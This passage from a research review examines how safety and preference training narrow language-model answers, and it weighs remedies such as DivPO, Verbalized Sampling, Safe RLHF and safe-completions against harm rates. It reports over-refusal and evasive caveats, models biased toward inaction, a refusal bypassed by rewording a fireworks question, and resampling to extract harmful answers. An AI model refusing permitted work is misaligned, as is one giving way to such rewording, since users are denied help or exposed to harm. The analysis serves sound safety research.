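Caution might also affect what models recommend. In October 2026, Wynes, Shah and Milardović published a test of 11 language models for status quo bias, a preference for keeping things as they are. According to the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), the models were twice as likely to support a policy already in place as the same policy when it was new.

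ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes a test of six chatbots on 24 dilemmas in which a climate benefit conflicted with animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedom or equality. The researchers varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100% and presented each version once as a new plan and once as an existing one, collecting 28,800 answers. In one dilemma, wind turbines would pause during bird migration, losing 1% of their emissions savings. A chatbot advised against introducing the pause, but when the pause was already policy, it advised against repealing it.

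On average, the chatbots supported existing plans 70% of the time and new ones 34% of the time. The reported odds of support were 7.5 times higher for existing plans. The averages alone give an odds ratio of 4.5, so the higher figure presumably comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the dilemmas. Both figures compare odds, not probabilities, so DeWeerdt (2026), in *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action*, incorrectly describes support as "7.5 times more likely". Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation, and two newer models showed the same pattern.

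A harm penalty could produce this bias if raters blame a model more for recommending a change that goes wrong than for recommending no change. But people also tend to favour the status quo, and a model could learn this from their writing. The preference may be reasonable, because an existing policy has usually passed some review and repealing it has its own drawbacks, so the two versions of a dilemma are not quite equivalent. The researchers found no strong sign of the bias in recipes or advice on home heating, which makes a general aversion to change less likely.

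A simpler explanation is a tendency to answer "no". In the turbine example, "no" keeps the old policy in place. If the other dilemmas were worded similarly, that tendency alone would look like a preference for the status quo.

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found two biases in models' moral advice. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did, even when acting would help more people. They also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice, which didn't happen with the human participants. After comparing models with and without fine-tuning, Cheung and colleagues concluded that these biases probably come from the training that turns a model into a chatbot. The comparison doesn't show which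 part of that training is responsible.

Moderate advice alone is also weak evidence of caution. According to EHN's *AI-generated climate solutions tend to favor small policy changes over bold action*, four chatbots consistently proposed incremental solutions to nine environmental problems. If most published policy advice is incremental too, a model could learn to give such advice even if training never penalized bold proposals.

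### Writers who use a model

A model's narrow outputs affect users' own work if users adopt its ideas. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, asked about 300 people to write very short stories. Some wrote unaided, while others could request either one idea or up to five from GPT-4. Other people judged the stories written with the model's ideas to be more creative, with the largest gains among the least creative writers. But those stories were more similar to each other, which no individual writer would have noticed.

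Writers who all took suggestions from one person might also produce similar stories, so the experiment doesn't show that GPT-4's ideas were unusually narrow. Researchers need to give some writers a base model to separate the effect of a shared source from the effect of post-training.

*Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2024) compares argumentative essays that people wrote alone, with the base model GPT-3, and with InstructGPT, its RLHF-trained successor. Only InstructGPT made the essays significantly less diverse. The loss came mainly from the model's text, while the writers' own sentences stayed about as varied as before. Sharing a model therefore doesn't necessarily make people's writing more uniform, and post-training probably contributed to the loss here. But OpenAI trained InstructGPT to be helpful and truthful as well as harmless, so the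 experiment can't isolate the effect of training for caution.

### Causes other than caution

A harm penalty could affect a model's answers even on harmless subjects such as random numbers, games, colours and metaphors, because a training step on one prompt can change the answers to others. But several ordinary causes would produce the same results in a model trained without a harm penalty.

Different developers train their models on much of the same text, which can make the models resemble each other before post-training begins and can also determine which facts they mention. Wright and colleagues compared models' claims about eight countries with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. For five of the countries, the claims reflected the English articles significantly more, and no country showed the opposite pattern. The researchers asked their questions in English, so the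 result is consistent with the models simply depending on English sources.

Developers also train models on text that other models wrote, as the Olmo 3 fine-tuning data illustrate. If two companies use answers from the same older assistant, their models may share its favourite phrases and advice. If the older assistant learned some of those habits from safety training, caution would spread to models whose developers never trained for it. Researchers couldn't tell where the similarity began by comparing only the finished models. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open, listing pretraining data, alignment, memorisation and contamination as possible causes.

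Another problem with comparing base models and assistants is that they usually receive different prompts. West and Potts kept the wording of their requests as similar as they could, but they used the format that suited each model. An assistant's format marks the text as a user's request, while a base model may treat the same request as part of a web page or a forum post. Some of the extra variety in the base model's answers could therefore come from uncertainty about what kind of text it is continuing. Researchers could measure this effect by giving an assistant the same plain text as the base model and seeing how much of the lost variety returns.

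Raters' tastes could explain much of the rest. In the poetry test, people's preferences correlated with pleasantness but not with originality. Xiao and colleagues showed that training with a small β can turn a slight majority preference into a near-certainty. A model could therefore end up writing almost only pleasant poems, even if many raters preferred original ones and nobody considered those harmful.

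## Attempts to restore variety, and their effect on harm

Developers have tried to restore variety by changing the reward, the KL penalty, the training data or the prompt. But a change that makes rare answers more common can also bring back answers that safety training removed on purpose. A good remedy would add variety only among acceptable answers, and only where it is useful.

### When variety is useful

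Dhingra argues that the value of variety depends on the purpose of the task. Someone who wants ideas for a story benefits from varied answers. On contested questions, a model that always gives the majority's view leaves out everyone else's. But an arithmetic problem has one correct answer, and a model should refuse to help build a weapon however the user rephrases, translates or disguises the request.

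There is also a case for uniformity in much ordinary work. In medicine, law and finance, professional standards often determine what counts as a good answer, and one departure from them can injure someone or cost them a lot of money. Companies want a chatbot to give every customer the same answer about refunds, and some legal frameworks require high-stakes systems to be traceable and auditable. Uniform answers are also easier to test, since a sample of a varied model's answers may not show how it will answer next time.

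Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, sort prompts into eight types and specify what should vary in each. Answers to "Name one Spanish-speaking country" can vary, but there is only one answer to which Spanish-speaking country is the largest. For a mathematics problem, the method can vary but the result can't. In their sampling technique, a model classifies the prompt and is then told to vary only what should vary for that type.

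The models answered each of 344 prompts five times. On questions with one correct answer, high temperatures and general requests for diversity produced about two different answers on average. With the task-dependent instructions, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet kept to one answer on these questions and gave two or three distinct methods for mathematics problems. The technique depends on classifying prompts correctly, which the commercial models did about 85% of the time and the open-weight models about half the time.

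The apparent conflict between variety and quality may come partly from how researchers measure them. When Jain and colleagues measured variety by vocabulary and quality with a reward model, GPT-4o's more varied answers scored much lower on quality. With measures suited to each task, the loss was negligible. In a study with 22 annotators, judge models given the task type matched people's judgments of meaningful difference better than general measures did. Their correlations with the majority's labels were 0.90 to 0.94, compared with 0.78 for embedding distance and 0.63 for vocabulary.

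None of the eight types covers dangerous requests. The question about chronic pain would count as a request for advice, so the technique would prompt the model for different views without ruling out dangerous treatments.

### Changing the reward

GX-Chen and colleagues correct the imbalance that their theory predicts by raising the rewards of good answers that the reference model rarely gives. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), takes a common good answer a as an anchor. By their formula for the optimum, another good answer y becomes equally likely if its reward is

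R′(y) = R(a) + β log[π_ref(a)/π_ref(y)].

In the pain example, with β at 0.1, the anchor is A (physiotherapy). Small bonuses for B (non-opioid drugs) and C (the account of long-term opioid use) give each of the three about a third of the probability. The new rewards also cancel the cautious scorer's deductions from B and C, provided both still count as good.

The method therefore depends heavily on correctly separating good answers from bad ones. If the harm check missed H, the answer with a dangerous dose, H would receive 0.14 points more than A, and its probability would rise from a tenth in the reference model to a quarter. A wrongly approved answer gets a larger bonus the rarer it is. In tests on language tasks and molecule design, GX-Chen and colleagues report more diversity with no loss of quality for both directions of KL.

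Sinha and colleagues instead divide each outcome's reward by its current probability. Without a KL penalty, this makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards. If A, B and C earn 1 point and H earns 0.1, H gets 3% of the probability. The usual optimum suppresses H much more. With β at 0.1, the same gap would make H about 8,000 times rarer relative to A than it was in the reference model. This method suits a task with many equally good outcomes, but a harmful answer has to score almost exactly zero to disappear.

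### Changing the penalty

A KL penalty does two things at once. It discourages answers that have a low probability under the reference model, and it rewards a spread of answers. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give each part its own weight. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, maximises

average reward + α H(π) − β H(π, π_ref),

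where H(π) is the entropy of the trained model's answers and H(π, π_ref) is the average of −log π_ref over those answers. The optimum is proportional to

π_ref(y)^(β/α) exp(R(y)/α).

When α equals β, this is the ordinary KL optimum. Raising α above β works like raising the temperature on whole answers instead of single tokens. Suppose 80% of raters prefer one of two answers and the reference model gives both equally often. Training with both weights at 0.1 produces the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time, while raising α to 1 reproduces the 80 to 20 split.

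Slocum and colleagues compared the method with DPO on Mistral-7B-Instruct, using three measures of diversity and three of quality. For every pairing, the method gave a better trade-off between diversity and quality than raising DPO's sampling temperature. DPO at a high temperature produced many non-words, while the new method's text stayed mostly readable, although its quality eventually fell too. On hard school mathematics problems with 128 attempts, the new method beat ordinary DPO by 10%. DPO remained better on easy and medium problems, where a model gains little from trying different approaches.

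The entropy term also applies to harmful answers. With β at 0.1 and α at 0.2, the method is equivalent to the entropy bonus described earlier, which left H at about one in 400 under the cautious scorer. Doubling the penalty on H reduces H to about one in 60,000 and leaves C at 4%. A developer who uses this method would therefore also need to strengthen the harm penalty.

Weakening the KL penalty can widen the range of problems a model solves in many attempts, but it often makes training unstable or lowers accuracy on a single attempt, according to *SAGE* (2026), a paper on training models to reason. Li et al. (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, change the kind of penalty instead. They draw samples from the initial model and use forward KL or a similar measure to keep the new model from losing those answers. This improved both pass@1 and pass@k in mathematics and database queries.

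That result seems to contradict GX-Chen and colleagues, who found that forward KL need not produce variety. The two findings are compatible if the penalty preserves solutions that the initial model already had without making rare ones common. Preserving those solutions may be enough in mathematics, where the checker rejects wrong answers. In safety training, the penalty would help preserve harmful answers too.

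### Rewarding unusual good answers

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the DPO loss but changes which answers it compares. The method, DivPO, samples many answers to a prompt, scores them with a reward model, and selects a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. The preferred answer is the most unusual one in the high-scoring group, and the rejected answer is the most ordinary one in the low-scoring group. Because the model often gives the rejected answer, penalising it should initially spread probability across the alternatives instead of concentrating it on one.

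Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct used the name Astrid more than 10% of the time when prompted to invent a person. Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) made the names, cities and occupations up to 45.6% more varied than Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) did, with somewhat higher quality scores. It also made stories 74.6% more varied, with similar win rates.

The gains may not carry over to other tasks. In *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026) tested their own version of DivPO on three models and counted distinct answers on NoveltyBench. The count didn't change for one model and fell by 6% and 4% for the others. They suggest that a method that only selects among a model's own answers can't recover answers the model has almost stopped giving.

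Reinforcement learning can reward unusual answers directly. According to *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), DARLING multiplies a quality score by a diversity score, so a worthless answer gets no reward for being different. In preliminary experiments, Jain and colleagues replaced DARLING's general diversity score with their task-dependent one. The change produced more of the differences that matter for each task and let training discourage variety on prompts with one correct answer.

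*Forty Shades of Blue* introduces another method, MoDA, which trains one model to play six numbered roles. The prompt identifies each role only by number, as in "You are role 1". An answer earns a reward for differing from the most similar of the other five roles' answers, but only if it passes a quality threshold based on five answers from the original model. Further penalties discourage tricks such as switching language or writing at great length.

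When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the original Qwen3-8B gave 18 different shades and the MoDA model gave 40. On the paper's diversity tests, the effective number of answers was 4.4 for MoDA and 2.9 for DivPO. MoDA's average accuracy on seven general tests was also 10.3 percentage points higher than the original model's. Without a role number, the model gives a single answer in its standard way, so a company could use the roles for brainstorming and leave them out for medical advice. The quality threshold doesn't guarantee safety, because it depends on a general reward model and starts from the score of the original model's worst sampled answer.

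### Using the base model's variety

Two other methods use the base model to recover answers that the assistant rarely gives. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) put a short description of the topic, type of text and main events before each pretraining document. The model learns to write such a description before the text itself. During fine-tuning, it learns to respond to a given description, but the training loss excludes the description. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't directly teach the model to choose the narrow range of subjects in the fine-tuning data.

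After training, the model writes a description as a plan and then an answer that follows it. In a test on stories, the method closed about 85% of the gap in variety between a 2.5-billion-parameter base model and its ordinarily fine-tuned version. It also gave a better balance between variety and quality. But a developer can't easily add the method to an existing model, because it changes pretraining. The method also deliberately preserves the base model's range of subjects, so if a plan is dangerous, the fine-tuned response has to make it safe.

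Samuel and colleagues developed ReDiPO, a method for existing models. They sample 16 answers to each prompt from the base model and 16 from the assistant. The assistant then rewrites the base model's answers in its own style. A safety judge removes harmful answers, and a reward model removes poor ones. DPO then compares answers with similar reward scores and favours the one that differs more from all the others.

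In a check of 30 answers per model, the rewriting step kept the original topic at least partly in only 70% to 93% of cases. Even so, the average number of distinct answers out of ten rose from 2.6 to 6.0 in Qwen3-4B, from 5.6 to 7.4 in OLMo-3-7B and from 5.2 to 7.4 in LLaMA-3.1-8B. When the researchers chose pairs at random for OLMo, almost all of the gain disappeared. Quality mostly held up, but LLaMA's score on a test of following precise instructions fell from 74% to 68%.

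### Verbalized Sampling

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace much of the narrowing to raters' preference for familiar text. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have seen before and to judge text that is easy to read as more truthful. If raters reward familiarity, the reward becomes

R(y) = R_true(y) + τ log π_ref(y),

where R_true is the answer's real quality and τ is the strength of the preference. Putting this into the KL optimum gives

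π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + τ/β) exp(R_true(y)/β).

Equally good answers no longer keep their original ratios. In the pain example, with τ and β both at 0.1, the ratio of A to B to C changes from 4:3:2 to 16:9:4, even without any penalty for risk. A's share of the acceptable answers rises from 44% to 55%, and C's falls from 22% to 14%.

To test for this preference, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. Raters tended to call an answer more helpful if a base model gave it a higher probability per token. The estimated τ was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. These estimates can't be used directly in the formula, which uses the probability of the whole answer. Equally correct answers can also differ in clarity, so some of the apparent preference for familiar text may be a reasonable preference for better writing.

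To restore variety, Zhang and colleagues prompt the model for five answers, each with a probability, and tell it to sample from its full distribution or from answers with a probability below 0.10. The model writes these probabilities as text, and they need not match the probabilities with which it actually produces the answers. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model that always tells the same joke when asked for one has to produce a range of jokes when asked for a distribution. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states in this way, its stated probabilities closely matched how often the states appeared in a large collection of web text.

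In creative writing, the prompt increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. People who rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar) also found the texts more varied.

| Prompt | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1.90 | 2.74 | 1.83 |
| A list of answers | 2.07 | 2.76 | 2.93 |
| A list with probabilities | 2.39 | 3.06 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a list accounted for almost all of the gain. The basic version of the prompt lowered quality somewhat, though less in larger models. A version that asked the model to reason first improved quality in the larger models. On factual questions with many correct answers, the models gave more of those answers and were still almost always correct. Zhang and colleagues also tested safety and report that the prompt increased variety without making the models less safe.

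*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent advantage in asking for probabilities. With a limit of 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o's coverage was 92.8% when the prompt asked for all the answers and 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. The main benefit may therefore come from putting several answers in one reply, where the model can avoid repeating itself.

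### How much a prompt can recover

Zhang and colleagues tested Verbalized Sampling, a prompting method, on poems at each stage of Tülu 3's training. The base model had a diversity score of 45.4%. After DPO, the model scored 10.8% with a direct request and about 30%, or two thirds of the base model's level, with Verbalized Sampling. This casts doubt on Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that the lost variety is no longer in a model's weights, which would leave a prompt little to recover.

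Other results suggest that prompts recover only part of the loss. Springer and colleagues asked models to brainstorm before writing a story, or to write several different stories in one reply. Both increased variety, but neither closed the gap to the base model. Samuel and colleagues found that asking their assistants for diverse answers worked much less well than ReDiPO. Yun, An and colleagues report in *The Price of Format* that raising the temperature isn't enough either, and that the markers in a chat format also restrict a model's answers.

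These results are consistent with each other if post-training makes many answers unlikely without erasing them. Karouzos and colleagues removed the model's reasoning but still sampled one answer at a time, so their test couldn't show how much variety a request for several answers would restore. Some of the base model's variety also consists of bad poems and stories that wander off the subject, so the remaining gap in variety is not entirely a loss.

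### Different words, similar plots

A remedy can raise a diversity score without making outputs more varied in ways readers would notice. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* (2026) found that stories' emotional arcs and openings still became less varied when models went through training designed to preserve diversity. Scores based on vocabulary or embeddings can miss this, because two stories with different characters, settings and words may still move from loss to reconciliation in the same way.

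The paper's preliminary explanation is that the reward implicitly favours certain patterns, which training amplifies. This would be a serious problem for methods that reward embedding distance, as MoDA does. The model could score well on diversity by changing the setting, and on quality by keeping the plot that the reward model scores highly. Developers could instead reward differences in plot, but they would also have to think of every other feature that matters.

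### Why variety can increase exposure to harm

Suppose one answer in 1,000 is harmful. If the answers are independent, the chance that 100 of them include at least one harmful answer is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

A model that always gives the same safe answer won't give a harmful one, however often someone asks. When answers vary, the risk of a harmful one matters most if the user wants it, because that user can keep asking until it appears. Asking for five answers at a time reduces the number of requests needed.

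Variety among acceptable answers doesn't add to this risk. If 99.9% of the probability is on acceptable answers, the risk is the same whether they all recommend physiotherapy or cover six treatments. The risk grows when a method also makes harmful answers more common. In the Soft Preference Learning example, the chance of seeing H at least once in 100 answers rises from 0.1% to 22% if the developer doesn't strengthen the harm penalty.

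Methods that spread probability only among approved answers avoid this increase if the filter is accurate. Suppose 5% of a base model's answers are harmful, and a filter catches 90% of those without rejecting any good ones. About one in 190 of the remaining answers is harmful, so a method that picked preferred answers at random from these would rarely choose a harmful one. A method that picked the most unusual answer could choose a harmful one far more often, because a harmful answer that the filter missed may be quite unlike the usual advice.

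A filter can also be too strict. If it rejects every careful account of long-term opioid use, a diversity reward will spread probability only among the other treatments. Classifiers that mistake a minority dialect for toxic language would also remove some of the variety developers most want to restore.

### What the harm tests found

Most work on these remedies measures diversity and quality without testing for harm.

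| Remedy | Harm test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ReDiPO | Direct requests from HarmBench, three models | Slightly fewer harmful responses, within the margin of error |
| DivPO, as tested by Samuel and colleagues | The same | Little change |
| DDPO, as tested by Samuel and colleagues | The same, one model | Many more harmful responses |
| Verbalized Sampling | Separate safety test | No loss of safety reported |
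| MARA, Soft Preference Learning, annotations, MoDA | None in the main results | Unknown |

Samuel and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence. Each cell in the next table gives the average number of distinct answers out of ten, followed by the share of harmful requests that received a harmful response.

| Version | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.8 / 41% | 8.2 / 55% | 8.8 / 53% |
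| Assistant | 2.6 / 4.2% | 5.6 / 10.4% | 5.2 / 22.5% |
| Assistant, then DPO | 2.6 / 6.3% | 5.2 / 9.2% | 3.7 / 36.7% |
| Assistant, then DivPO | 2.6 / 5.0% | 5.2 / 9.2% | 5.0 / 25.0% |
| Assistant, then ReDiPO | 6.0 / 2.9% | 7.4 / 8.3% | 7.4 / 19.2% |

The base models are both the most varied and the most harmful, but variety and harm don't always increase together. Ordinary DPO made LLaMA less varied and more harmful. ReDiPO made all three assistants much more varied without a measurable increase in harm. Its small reductions in harm could be due to chance. The published rates are all consistent with a test of 240 requests, in which case Qwen's improvement would be a difference of three responses.

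HarmBench contains openly harmful requests, while ReDiPO's training used harmless ones, such as brainstorming and creative writing. The test therefore shows that the models still refused most dangerous requests, but it doesn't show whether their more varied answers to harmless questions included more dangerous advice. It also gives one overall rate for each model, not the chance that a persistent user would eventually get a harmful answer. A lower rate could come from a model refusing more requests in general, including harmless ones, and none of the other four benchmarks was designed to measure that.

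DDPO, which gives more weight in the DPO loss to unusual preferred answers, increased harmful responses much more than ReDiPO did. Samuel and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with both methods on prompts from DDPO's creative-writing data. DDPO produced 6.8 distinct answers out of ten, with a harmful response rate of 29.6%. ReDiPO produced 5.9, with a rate of 7.5%, compared with 4.2% for the original assistant. DDPO also lowered the model's score for following precise instructions to 57%, while ReDiPO kept it at 82%. DDPO's extra harm may therefore reflect general damage to the assistant's training as much as the added variety.

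## Attempts to make safety training less broad

The remedies in the previous section are meant to restore variety to an already narrow model without bringing back harmful outputs. Developers have also changed safety training itself so that it suppresses fewer acceptable answers. They have mostly tried to reduce unnecessary refusals, and have rarely checked how varied the remaining answers are.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

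In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) separated helpfulness from harm throughout training. Crowdworkers marked each answer as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm, then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The safety labels and harmlessness rankings trained a cost model, which gives harmful answers a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost.

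Crowdworkers agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69% and 67%) than when they gave a single overall preference (62%). Separate judgments also help with Anthropic's earlier problem of crowdworkers rewarding evasive replies. An evasive reply can still be rated more harmless, but that no longer makes it the better answer overall.

Ideally, no answer would have a positive cost. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so Dai and colleagues limit the average instead. They maximise E[R] subject to

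E[C] + d ≤ 0,

where d sets how strict the limit is. In practice, training maximises E[R] − λ(E[C] + d) and keeps adjusting the multiplier λ. It rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls once the model is safe enough, though never below zero. A fixed penalty gives harm the same weight however safe the model has become.

Three rounds of this training reduced the share of test prompts to which Alpaca-7B, a small assistant, gave harmful answers from 53% to 2.5%. Human judges also found its answers more helpful. By the third round the model was safe enough that training mainly improved its helpfulness.

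For comparison, Dai and colleagues trained models with seven fixed penalties, weighted from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less sacrificed harmlessness, and weights of 5 or more sacrificed helpfulness. Weights of 1 and 2 came closer but still did worse than the adjustable penalty. Under a KL penalty, as explained earlier, a limit on average harm has the same optimum as some fixed harm penalty, so either the right weight lay between the ones they tried, or changing the weight during training helped the model reach a better result. In practice, an adjustable penalty lets a developer choose an acceptable level of harm without searching for the weight that produces it.

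The method can still narrow a model, because the cost model ranks harmless answers against each other. Suppose two safe answers are equally helpful, but the physiotherapy answer has a cost of −3 and the careful account of long-term opioid use has a cost of −1. If λ equals β, training multiplies the odds in favour of physiotherapy by e², or about 7.4. The effect disappears only if λ falls to zero. Dai and colleagues also tried replacing the ranking-based cost with a safety classifier's score, but this reduced harm much less. The rankings that made the method effective may therefore also favour some acceptable answers over others.

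Later methods mostly change the limit. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF requires high confidence that the model meets the limit, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs so that very safe answers can't offset very dangerous ones. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. None of these changes helps if the cost model scores an acceptable answer as harmful.

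Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, change how training combines helpfulness and harmlessness. A developer can train for both by minimising a weighted sum of their DPO losses, but a training step that reduces the sum may make the model worse on one of the goals. Their method adjusts each step towards one that improves both, and uses the developer's weights to cap the adjustment. When harmlessness had most of the weight, the resulting models were slightly less harmless than those trained with rival methods, but much more helpful.

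### Judging the answer instead of the request

Traditional refusal training teaches a model to answer fully or refuse, depending on whether it judges the request harmful. That judgment can depend heavily on wording. OpenAI's o3 fully answered a technical question about igniting a fireworks compound from a distance but refused a blunter request for the same information. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes the method OpenAI adopted for GPT-5, in which training is based on the safety of the answer.

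To create fine-tuning examples, the method first has a model read each prompt with the relevant safety policy and choose one of three responses: a full answer, general guidance without dangerous details, or a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. The model being trained learns to produce these responses without seeing the policy.

In the reinforcement learning stage, one scorer rates the safety of each answer, s, from 0 to 1, and another rates its helpfulness, h, on the same scale. The reward is

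r = h × s.

An answer can get a high helpfulness score (h) by doing what the user asked, or by serving the user's underlying needs with useful alternatives or a well-explained refusal. A clearly dangerous answer gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a safe but useless answer gets very little.

The next table applies the formula to the chronic pain question, using invented scores. The last column shows how training would change each answer's odds relative to the physiotherapy answer, given a KL penalty with β = 0.1.

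| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physiotherapy | 1 | 0.9 | 0.90 | none |
| Careful account of opioids, rated safe | 1 | 0.9 | 0.90 | none |
| The same account, rated borderline | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 | divided by 6 |
| "Ask your doctor" and nothing else | 1 | 0.3 | 0.30 | divided by about 400 |
| Dangerous dose | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | divided by about 8,000 |

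Among answers with a perfect safety score, only helpfulness affects the reward, so the safety scorer no longer ranks good answers against each other. This removes one cause of narrowing identified in the theory. But the third row shows that a cautious scorer can still make a good answer rare, and small differences in helpfulness have the same effect as small differences in harm.

### Results for three kinds of request

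OpenAI's researchers trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe-completions, and kept the rest of the training the same. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many ways besides their safety training. Each model gave four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. A language model sorted the prompts by apparent intent and graded the answers, rating the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4.

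| Apparent intent | Safety, controlled experiment | Helpfulness, controlled experiment | Safety, GPT-5 Thinking against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | about the same | slightly higher | higher |
| Dual-use (could be harmless or harmful) | higher | slightly higher | 9 points higher |
| Malicious | about the same | more than 1 point higher | 10 points higher |

The largest gain in helpfulness was on malicious requests, which are the least relevant to narrowing. Over-refusal concerns harmless requests, where the gain was small. On the grading scale, a flat refusal scores 1, a reply with safety information scores 2, and a reply with concrete alternatives scores 3. A model could therefore gain a point or more on malicious requests just by refusing more politely and constructively.

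Safe-completion training also reduced the share of unsafe answers that could cause moderate or serious harm. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers fell into those two categories, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. In the controlled experiment, safety on these prompts did not change and helpfulness rose by about half a point. The safe-completion model did give slightly more unsafe answers to malicious requests about illegal activity, but the researchers think these extra failures were mostly less severe.

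The model that graded safety used OpenAI's policies, so its grades could favour a method built around them. People who hadn't seen the policies reached similar conclusions on 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. In the controlled experiment, they rated 90% of the safe-completion answers and 87% of the refusal-trained model's answers as safe. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's answer more helpful 30% of the time. Safe-completion training also reduced the share of clearly unsafe answers by a third.

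### Stated rules and measured refusals

OpenAI changed its written rules along with its training. Its earlier policy on illegal activity required models to refuse any prompt that asked for advice on wrongdoing or came too close to asking for it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* treats this as a drawback, because newer models can give useful general information without enabling a crime. Under the revised policy, models consider whether an answer would make a harmful act materially easier. They may give a broad overview of how thieves steal cars, for example, but must still refuse when the user clearly states an intention to cause harm.

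A rule of this kind describes what OpenAI wants, and a model may behave differently. The rule also affects the measurements, because an answer that broke the old policy may comply with the new one. Fewer refusals can therefore reflect a different standard as well as better judgment.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 while giving more helpful answers to legitimate ones. OpenAI also found it less likely to refuse harmless requests or to add excessive or judgmental caveats. Refusal rates don't measure caveats or evasive replies, so the finding about caveats is useful.

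These comparisons have two weaknesses. OpenAI built its main safety benchmarks from conversations that its existing models had handled poorly, which gives a new model an advantage over those models. The company also tests the model without the filters it is deployed with, so users may see more refusals than the results suggest, as with the filtered Claude models described earlier.

OpenAI has also made caution depend on the user. It trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from people it has flagged as potentially high-risk. Users who appear to be under 18 get stricter limits on subjects such as eating disorders and dangerous challenges, in line with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Liu and colleagues tested a similar adjustable risk level, but here the company sets it. This approach could give most adults fuller answers, but the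 model would refuse some acceptable requests from a toxicologist wrongly flagged as high-risk.

### Finding the harmless purpose of a request

A model can often give a useful answer to an alarming request if it first works out what the user might legitimately need. *SHARD* (Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a training method. The model rewrites a sensitive prompt to bring out a plausible harmless purpose, then uses the new prompt to revise its original answer. A judge model keeps only the revisions it rates as more helpful. The model then trains on the original prompts paired with the revised answers, so it can give such answers without the extra steps.

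The rewriting follows guidelines based partly on John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which permits restrictions on people only to prevent harm to others. The guidelines also favour the smallest restriction that would prevent the harm. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B had refused to describe a racial group's typical fashion because of concerns about stereotypes. With the method, it gave an overview of the culture and included suitable caveats.

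Manoranjan and colleagues tested seven models on two sets of sensitive prompts. After training, judges preferred Llama-3.1-8B's new answer 89.7% of the time and its original answer 9.1%. Training on revisions written by a much larger model gave a slightly worse result, 83.4% to 16.3%. This fits Huang and colleagues' suspicion that examples close to a model's own style do less damage. The method didn't help either Mistral model.

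The benefit depended strongly on how harmful the prompt looked. The next table compares the revised answers with the originals on one of the two prompt sets. The results are averaged over the seven models and come from before any training on the revisions. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Prompt | Revised answer more helpful | Original answer more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 31.9% | 32.0% |
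| Mildly sensitive | 36.3% | 38.8% |
| Moderately harmful | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| Highly harmful | 63.4% | 21.4% |

The method therefore improved replies to prompts that models usually refuse, but on average did not improve replies to plainly harmless ones. The models probably already answered most of those well.

The gains didn't come with a clear increase in harm. The judge nearly always rated the old and new answers as equally safe, and a separate safety classifier rated between 91.5% and 100% of the new ones as safe, depending on the model and test. The evidence on helpfulness is somewhat weaker, because the same judge selected the training answers and scored the results. It agreed with the majority of human raters on 75.5% of helpfulness comparisons in a sample of 50. Two other judge models that weren't used in the selection supported the overall result.

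The training could also make answers uniform in a new way, because every revised answer follows the same guidelines and moves from the literal request towards a legitimate need. A model might learn to turn every question about drugs into advice on reducing harm, including a novelist's question about what a character would experience. Manoranjan and colleagues' comparisons of single answers wouldn't reveal this pattern.

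### Learning safety from the model's own answers

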